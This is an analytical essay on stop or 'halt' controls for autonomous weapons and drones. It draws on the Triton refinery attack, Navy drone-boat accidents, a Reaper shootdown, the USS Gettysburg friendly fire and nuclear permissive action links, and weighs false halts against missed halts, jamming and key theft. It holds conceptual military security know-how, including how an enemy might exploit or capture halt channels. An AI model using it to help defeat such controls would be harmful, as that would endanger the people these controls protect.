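### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a Saudi refinery, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea. The system's Triconex controllers constantly check for dangerous conditions. If enough of them detect a problem, they shut down the process automatically.

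The intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs. An American grand jury later indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the plan was to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally. No court has tested these allegations. In halt-channel terms, the intruders captured the channel to cause a missed halt.

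The intruders caused false halts unintentionally. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) explains that the controllers shut the process down safely when a check of their own code failed. After the first shutdown, in June, the manufacturer's specialists tested the controller, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted with the intruders still inside. A second, more dramatic shutdown on 4 August kept the plant down for more than a week, and investigators found that the malware had compromised at least six controllers.

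The stopping rule greatly helped the refinery's owner here. If the controllers had kept running after the failed check, the refinery might have operated for months with no working protection and nobody aware of it. The owner was also lucky. StJohn-Green, in *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, thinks the intruders probably made a mistake that triggered the check, and more careful intruders might not have. The June shutdown did little good because nobody recognised it as the result of an attack. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a possible attack whenever a safety system fails.

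Investigators worried that the intruders had left behind fail-deadly programs, which would do damage as soon as they lost their connection. Removing the intruders would then have set the programs off. An army that finds an enemy in its control station would have the same worry about its drones.

The intruders could rewrite only controllers left in "program" mode, a maintenance setting selected by turning a key on the unit itself. If staff had turned the keys back after maintenance, the intruders could not have installed the malware remotely, even with stolen passwords.

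### A moment to stop and hours to restart

| Case | What the attacker did | Result | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish trains, 2023 | Forged a stop signal | False halts | From a slight delay to two and a half hours |
| German trains, 2022 | Silenced the radio by cutting cables | False halt | About three hours |
| American train brakes, 2025 | Nothing known, but forging is possible | None so far | Not applicable |
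| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Captured the safety controllers | Two false halts instead of the intended missed halt | More than a week after the second |

Only the German case involves a system that stopped because it received no signal. The Polish trains stopped because they accepted a forged order. A drone designed to keep operating through silence would also accept one if it could not tell real orders from forged ones. The Polish incidents therefore show a weakness in authenticating orders and are not an argument against stopping on silence.

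The recovery times are worrying for an army because most of these systems took hours to restart, while enemy vehicles in the running example need only five minutes to cross the border. But operators spent much of the restart time on repairs and checks that a drone might not need if its weapons unlock as soon as contact returns.

But the refinery also restarted without finding out why it had stopped, and its intruders kept their access for at least another six weeks. Letting drones resume by themselves gives the fastest recovery from jamming, but it also delays the discovery of tampering the most. One compromise is to let drones resume in the air and, after they land, have engineers examine any that stopped without an obvious cause. But if each examination takes a day, an enemy that can cause a few such stops can keep part of the patrol on the ground.

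Railways can tolerate stopping by default because usually nobody is waiting to exploit a stoppage. Signals protect the track where a stopped train stands, and its passengers lose a few hours. The railway cases are therefore better evidence that people will trigger a stopping rule than of how much an army would lose if they triggered one.

### Boats that stopped in the way

A boat that stops at sea has no signals to protect it. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running software from Anduril, an American defence company. Boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. They drifted without power and became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning.

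The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a follow-up report, warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately.

The boats roughly followed the Pentagon's safety guide, under which an unmanned system should refuse commands it cannot accept and fall back on a preset action. Idling is a sensible preset action for a boat alone on calm water, but idle boats among other vessels at night are obstacles, and someone has to go out and retrieve them. In a war, the enemy might capture them first, along with any secret keys on board.

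Two months later, in July, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports that two rival companies made the boats and that the moving one appeared to continue on its course.

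The first boat had broken down without being ordered to stop. But a boat that had obeyed a halt order would have sat in the same place and been just as hard for the second boat to avoid. Halting one machine in a group is safe only if the others can detect it or are told that it has stopped.

Aircraft have the opposite problem, because most cannot stop where they are. If the border drones respond to a halt by flying home, all forty will arrive at about the same time. Suppose the base can land one every two minutes and each arrives with 30 minutes of fuel. Sixteen will land, and the other twenty-four will run out of fuel while they wait. The owner could prevent this by storing a different arrival time or several landing sites in each drone, but has to plan this before launch.

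### The safety lock that a radio message released

The most dangerous of the boat accidents happened on 23 June 2025 in a harbour in California, while support boats were towing drone boats out to sea for a test. The drones' engines were in neutral, and a safety lock was supposed to keep their autonomous mode off until they were well away from shore. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of them a message that released the lock.

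Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes the next three minutes. In autonomous mode the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every object, but it was still tied to its towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned back and moved toward the capsized boat. A second captain steered his boat between them, and a third pulled the first captain from the water. He was not seriously injured.

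This rule probably makes collisions rarer on the open sea, but it seems to have made this accident worse, because the drone could not get 80 metres away from the boat while a tow rope connected them. Designers had chosen the behaviour as a safe one for a different phase of the mission.

Early accounts were vaguer about the cause. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy command said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it. Manson's account draws on the later safety investigation and is probably more accurate.

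The lock was a remote interlock, a device that keeps a machine from doing something until a message from elsewhere permits it. Anyone able to send that message can start the machine. In this case a careless colleague sent it, but an enemy with stolen keys could have done the same. Requiring two separate actions to release the lock might have prevented the accident. Authentication would not have, because the operator was presumably entitled to send commands.

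After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats that blocks such commands, and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Like the key on the refinery's controllers, the button works against both careless colleagues and remote attackers. But it protects only people who can reach the boat before it moves. The captain in the water could not have pressed it while the boat was circling at speed, and nobody can press a button on a drone over the border. A short-range stop transmitter on each towboat would have given the captain some control, but it would also have added another set of keys for an enemy to steal.

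An owner could let radio messages lock a weapon but require a person standing beside it to unlock it. That rule suits a boat under tow, but a drone in the air would have to land before anyone could unlock it, so every false halt would end the patrol. An owner who wants drones to resume in mid-air has to allow remote unlocking, and should guard the unlocking message more strictly than the halt order. For example, one commander might halt the patrol alone, while restarting it would take two people with separate keys. An enemy that stole the halt key could then stop the drones but not make them fire again.

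### The Air Force shoots down its own drone

On 13 September 2009, an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan stopped responding to its pilot, who had been steering it by satellite from the United States. It kept flying towards Tajikistan, carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, commanders sent an F-15E fighter to destroy it.

In *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, Chivers, Gall and colleagues reconstructed the end of the flight from leaked military documents. Ground controllers chose an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the drone's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the aircraft, and the controllers steered it into a mountainside. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no civilian casualties. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's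 *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to fire came only "after exhausting all options". This was the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

The commanders could not know that the link was about to return. If they had waited and it had not returned, an armed American aircraft would have entered another country. The case of the jammed border drone involved the same problem, except that here the owner had to interpret the loss of contact.

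Shooting a drone down is the only kind of halt that doesn't depend on the drone's receiver, so an enemy can't prevent it by jamming the command link or trigger it by sending the drone forged orders. But it requires a fighter within reach and airspace where the fighter can operate. The Air Force had both over Afghanistan, and it had only one drone to stop. Stopping forty would take five fighters with eight missiles each, even if every missile hit, and an enemy with air defences would be shooting at the fighters.

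### The route home and the halts that nobody reports

American military drones normally carry a stored route to follow when they lose contact, so the Reaper's straight course towards the border was not the intended safe state. Other drones have also failed to return. In April 2009, a Predator (an older, smaller type) carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records that another lost contact that May and nobody found it.

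A Predator was lost after a fuel leak caught fire in its engine compartment on 22 June 2015. The Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board found that the fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls, so the drone lost contact with its pilot and could not fly the stored route meant for that situation.

The owner's own equipment can also cause the silence. A U.S. Department of Defense accident report describes a Reaper drone on its final approach to an airfield. The pilot had powered down a modem before landing, which cut the link to a second control station and left the drone with only one link. That link failed when the drone came within range of another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground. The drone crashed, at a cost of about $10.3 million.

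We can't calculate a failure rate from these crashes because nobody has published how many drones lost contact and flew home as planned. Chivers and colleagues reported in July 2010 that the Air Force was flying about 20 Predators and Reapers a day in Afghanistan, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Even ten a day comes to about 3,650 flights a year. If lost links were common on those flights, the stored route must usually have worked, but if they were rare, a few crashes might be a large share of them.

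News coverage also exaggerates how often halts end badly. Suppose a military halts its machines 1,000 times and ten of the halts end badly. If journalists report all ten and about one in a hundred of the uneventful ones, roughly half of the twenty or so halts on the public record will be failures, although the true failure rate is 1 percent. Much of the detail about the boats and the Reaper came from leaked documents, anonymous sources or videos passed to reporters, and people seldom leak stories about machines that stopped when they should have.

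StJohn-Green observes that victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet about an intrusion, and that some intrusions go undetected. An attack that stops a hundred trains is quickly reported, but a spy who has copied the keys to a halt channel will try to leave no trace until the keys are useful. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often stopped machines cause trouble and understate how often someone has captured the means of stopping them.

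A military could correct the first error by logging every lost link and every halt in its exercises, including those after which all the machines return safely to base. The second is harder to correct, because an owner can't log a theft it hasn't noticed.

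## Which mistake costs more, a halt that fails or a halt the enemy causes?

Accidents with boats and drones show that a stopped machine can do harm, but not whether it does more harm than a machine that won't stop. An owner needs that comparison to choose a default. If the probability of jamming, j, is the same whatever the owner wants, the owner's chance of stopping the weapon exceeds the enemy's by 1 − j under every default. The choice then depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does.

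### A decision rule for silence

Suppose a drone receives nothing, and let p be the chance that its owner wants it to stop, given the silence. If the drone carries on, it makes a mistake with probability p, which causes the loss from a missed halt, M. If it stops, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, which causes the loss from a false halt, F. Stopping has the lower expected loss if

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

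which is the same as

M / F > (1 − p) / p.

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis can reason in the same way. *The threshold model revisited* explains Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. For the drone, that threshold is F / (F + M). If a missed halt is ten times as bad as a false one, the drone should stop once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent, even if its owner probably wants it to continue.

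Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives p. Let w be the chance that the owner wants a stop before anyone considers the silence. Let a be the chance of silence if the owner wants a stop, and b the chance of silence if the owner doesn't. Then

p = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b), and (1 − p) / p = ((1 − w) / w) × (b / a).

The table works through two illustrations with invented figures.

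| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stop is wanted (w) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of silence if so (a) | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of silence otherwise (b) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that a stop is wanted, given silence (p) | 23% | 0.1% |
| Stop if a missed halt costs more than | 3.3 times a false halt | 999 times a false halt |

In the peacetime case, silence is strong evidence that something is wrong, because a fire or computer fault that makes the owner want a stop may also break the radio. In the war case, jamming makes silence equally likely whether or not something is wrong, so silence is no evidence of a problem and p stays at 0.1 percent.

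F should be the average loss from a false halt when the link is silent, which may be much higher than the average over the whole war. Suppose a false halt causes a loss of 1 unit in a quiet hour and 50 during an assault. Assaults take up 2 percent of hours, and the link fails 5 percent of the time in quiet hours and 90 percent of the time in assaults. The average loss is then about 2 units over all hours, but about 14 over the hours when the link is silent. An owner who set F at 2 would stop the drones too readily.

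### When the enemy learns the rule

An enemy can change b by jamming more. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) analyses a related problem, in which a defender must decide whether data came from an attacker or a harmless source, and the attacker chooses how its data will look. In such a game, the rates of false alarms and missed detections depend on both sides' choices.

If we assume that a false halt loses 1 unit and a missed halt loses 10, the peacetime figures give carrying on through silence an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.03 units. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01 units, a third as much. But if the owner makes stopping on silence the rule, the enemy may start jamming until 60 percent of the "continue" messages fail. The expected loss from stopping then rises to about 0.59 units, some twenty times the loss from carrying on.

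If the owner switches back, the enemy has less reason to jam, so the link improves and stopping looks better again on the new measurements. To avoid this cycle, the owner has to judge each rule by the jamming it would provoke. With the figures above, stopping is right only if a missed halt does more than 99 × 0.60 / 0.30 = 198 times as much harm as a false one, rather than 3.3 times.

This response has limits. Jamming takes equipment and reveals where the jammer is, and a neighbour that jams a border patrol every day in peacetime risks starting a war. The enemy can also change w by moving civilians in among its vehicles, which makes the commander more likely to want a halt. Drones that then stop when the channel goes silent also let the vehicles through.

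### Who bears the loss

The costs depend on the weapon, and often fall on different people.

| Weapon | Who suffers from a missed halt | Who suffers from a false halt | Which loss is usually larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Civilians near the target | Own troops, if the target is about to attack them | Missed halt |
| Ship's air defence | Own or civilian aircrew and passengers | The ship's own crew | False halt, during an attack |
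| Drone swarm | Civilians, and both sides if a truce fails | Own troops and the people they protect | Depends on whether anyone else can hold the line |
| Nuclear missile | The other side's cities, then the owner's if it retaliates | The owner's own people, if deterrence fails | Missed halt for one stray missile, false halt for the whole force |

A loitering munition is a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Suppose one is pursuing a mortar crew when a bus arrives, and a missed halt would kill ten passengers. A false halt would give the crew ten more minutes, in which it would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing a soldier. The missed halt would cause 1,000 times as many expected deaths, just enough to justify stopping even in the war illustration. If the crew were certain to kill a soldier, the ratio would be only ten, and carrying on would be right.

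A ship's crew can switch off its air defence without a radio link, but someone still has to realise that it should stop. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea, having mistaken them for cruise missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before it was hit, and the missile fired at the other passed a plane length or two behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute.

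According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had also failed without the watchstanders knowing, so the jets appeared as "unknown". In this case, a missing signal made an attack more likely.

Holding fire would also have been risky. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and in 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors aboard the frigate USS Stark. Suppose an unidentified contact is either a friendly jet with two people aboard or an attack that would kill 37. Holding fire is right only if the contact is more than 95 percent likely (37/39) to be friendly. If the ship's other defences would stop nine such attacks in ten, the threshold falls to 65 percent. The investigators still judged that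 shooting was wrong, because the captain had other information that pointed to a friendly aircraft.

Both of the ship's possible losses fall on the same navy, so its commanders have good reason to count them equally. With the border drones, the people at risk from a missed halt may have no say in the default. Suppose a missed halt would kill 200 refugees and a false halt would kill 20 soldiers. If the owner counts every life equally, the ratio is ten, and the drones should stop in the peacetime illustration and carry on in the war one. But if the owner counts a refugee's life as a tenth of a soldier's, the ratio falls to one, and the drones would carry on even in peacetime. The formula can't settle how much weight each life should have, but it makes the owner's choice visible.

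For nuclear missiles, which mistake is worse depends on how many missiles are involved and when it happens. Destroying one stray missile in peacetime does its owner very little harm, but losing the whole force in a war could be catastrophic. Frankel's disable code would address this by switching off the destruct function once a president had decided on war.

### Always and never

American nuclear planners call this tension the "always/never" problem, a phrase that Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, credit to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never detonate otherwise. Any safeguard can break, and a broken one may make the weapon a dud. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that when Sandia's engineers wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army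 objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable.

In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

In 1968 the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical limits that remain essentially the same today. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* gives them as follows.

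| Situation | Maximum chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the arming signals | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| An accident such as a crash or fire, before the enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
| The high explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million of a yield above four pounds of TNT |

If weapons that just met the second limit were in thirty accidents, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would be about 1 in 33,000.

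Engineers can't test a weapon a billion times, so they combine several safeguards. A "strong link" is a switch that passes the arming signal only after receiving a specific, complicated pattern, and locks itself in the safe position if the pattern is wrong. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs to work but that fails in a fire before the strong link does. Two safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 meet the one-in-a-million limit only if they fail independently. Weaver notes that this independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon grows more complex.

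These limits cover accidents, not theft or sabotage. Rowan warns in *A Perfect Record* that the risk assessments are subjective and may not adequately account for human error.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Unlike a halt channel, it works before anyone releases the weapon. In the terms used for door locks, it is fail-secure.

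*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, explains why the United States wanted such locks. After the Cuban missile crisis, an adviser to President Kennedy reported that American bombs in Germany and Turkey sat on allied aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry said he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

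Kennedy ordered technical controls for about 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO commands. Twenty years after PAL development began, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. The codes later grew to six and then twelve digits. A twelve-digit code has a trillion possible combinations, compared with ten thousand for a four-digit code, but it also gives a tired crew more digits to enter correctly.

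Commanders who feared being unable to fire had a reason to weaken the locks. According to Bruce Blair, Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. Others say the eight zeros were a different code. An army that fears false halts might be tempted to weaken the halt controls on its drones, for example by leaving a permission timer at its maximum.

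PALs are most useful before a president authorises an attack. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the danger of unauthorised launches grows after a first limited strike, and that no command system can provide both the flexibility a war requires and tight control of nuclear weapons. The border commander has a milder version of this problem, since precautions that suit a quiet night may get in the way during an assault.

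### Measuring the "always" half

In 2020 US Strategic Command issued an instruction on testing nuclear weapons. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) shows that the instruction sets out two measures of reliability and does not combine them. One is the chance that a warhead detonates at its target, leaving aside enemy action. The other is the chance that a crew receives a valid order and does everything needed to carry it out. The military reports the second figure to identify problems but leaves it out when calculating how likely a weapon is to arrive.

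In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, so the combined chance of success is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. A planner who looked only at the missile would overestimate the chance of success by 13.5 percentage points. Hayes worries that such overconfidence could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

The same multiplication gives the reliability of a halt channel. If a drone's receiver works 999 times in 1,000 but the commander notices the problem and sends the order soon enough in only 85 percent of cases, the halt succeeds about 85 percent of the time, and a better receiver would hardly help. Likewise, the Gettysburg's crew needed someone to recognise the mistake sooner.

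Measuring the link in peacetime doesn't solve the problem either. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, though he couldn't effectively explain how the system achieved this. But nobody was attacking the system during those months. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, who argued that no single probability can describe communications during a nuclear war, because links would fail, recover and fail again as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and ground stations were destroyed. An owner could still measure how a halt channel performs against particular jammers at particular distances, which would be more useful than a single percentage.

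### One order or a thousand

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false halt during a patrol. On average, the army loses the use of one drone. If all the drones accept the same key, and the enemy has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing it, the average loss from theft is also one drone, but the army loses the use of either none or all 1,000.

| | Separate risk for each drone | One shared key |
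|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one stops | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten or more stop | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop | Practically none | 0.1% |

The average is misleading because losing 1,000 drones at once is much worse than losing one drone on each of 1,000 patrols. If the harm grows with the square of the number stopped, the shared key is about 500 times as dangerous. An army that runs two patrols a day, with the same risk each time, would have a 52 percent chance of losing the whole force at least once within a year.

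The opposite is true of missed halts, as it was with the forty drones. If each of the thousand has an independent 0.1 percent risk of missing the order, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one carries on, compared with 0.1 percent if the risk comes from a single shared fault.

In 2022, one order from a supplier, not an enemy, reportedly cut off many Ukrainian units at once. Both sides in the war have used the Starlink satellite network for communications and drones. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Elon Musk ordered the service shut off over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive that year. Front-line units lost their connections, which disabled drones and disrupted artillery, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

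In February 2026 Ukraine wanted to cut off the thousands of Starlink terminals that Russian forces were reportedly using. A blanket shutdown would have hit its own army too (The Washington Times, 2026). Starlink's operator, SpaceX, instead began deactivating terminals in Ukraine that were not registered on either of two Ukrainian systems, one military and one civilian, according to Carnegie Politika (2026). The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) reports that Russian communications got worse. A Ukrainian defence ministry adviser said the change caused no serious problems for Ukraine's forces. SpaceX could be selective because it could tell the terminals apart, but this required each Ukrainian terminal to be registered first.

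### Codes for each unit

An army could divide its 1,000 drones into 25 units of 40, each with its own halt code. An enemy that stole one code could then stop only 4 percent of the force. But if an officer needs 20 seconds to check and send each order, halting all 25 units would take more than eight minutes. A computer could send all the codes almost instantly, but an enemy that captured the computer would have every code.

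Nuclear planners faced a similar problem when they wanted one presidential message to unlock many batches of weapons with different codes, without letting a technician who learned one weapon's code during maintenance work out the master code. The solution is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. It prevents a technician, or an enemy who captures a drone, from working out the master code, but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing that code at headquarters.

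Designers can go further and give each drone a key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in its own chip. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) proposes such a system. Once the owner discovers that an enemy has captured a drone, the ground station adds that drone to a list, and the other drones refuse to communicate with it.

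Separate keys help less if the drones trust one another. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls a few drones can spread harmful influence through the links between them. Most systems check a drone's identity only when it joins, so the other drones might accept a false position or a relayed stop order from a drone that was taken over after it joined. Requiring every halt order to carry the commander's own proof of authenticity would keep the drones from accepting such a stop order, but they could still accept a false position.

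### Splitting the authority to halt

An owner can also split a halt code, such as a missile's destruct code, among several people using secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented in 1979. In a simple version, the code is the point where a secret straight line crosses an axis, and each keyholder gets a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the code, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line and therefore the code. The textbook chapter extends the idea to a rule under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon.

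The next table compares arrangements for halting all 1,000 drones. We assume that each keyholder takes a random time to respond, two minutes on average, and that the enemy has a 1 percent chance of stealing any one key. Each drone attacks about once an hour.

| Who must agree | Average wait | Attacks during the wait | Enemy gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 2 minutes | 33 | 1% |
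| Both of two officers | 3 minutes | 50 | 0.01% |
| Any one of five | 24 seconds | 7 | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 54 seconds | 15 | 0.1% |

Requiring two particular officers to act makes theft much harder but slows urgent halts. Letting any two of five act is safer than relying on one named officer, and faster because the owner doesn't have to wait for someone who is asleep or dead. It still takes more than twice as long as letting any one of the five act alone.

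These figures depend on the keyholders being independent, and people often aren't. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six missiles whose live nuclear warheads nobody had noticed. Five successive checks should have caught the mistake. If each check missed one error in ten, independently of the others, all five would miss the same error once in 100,000 times. But the crews had come to rely on one another and had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Likewise, two officers who always approve each other's orders provide little more protection than one.

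Split authority also worked during the Cuban missile crisis. The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but three officers had to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. Splitting the authority to halt, rather than to attack, makes an attack harder to stop, so an owner should split it more sparingly.

The number of people needed to order a halt could depend on how many drones it would stop. One officer might be able to halt a unit of forty, while halting the whole force would take any two of five keyholders. If refugees reached one stretch of road, the local officer could act alone, and a truce usually leaves time to find a second keyholder. A dangerous software fault in every drone would be harder, because about fifteen attacks would happen during the wait for the second keyholder. In the meantime, the unit officers could start halting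 their own drones, provided somebody had warned them.
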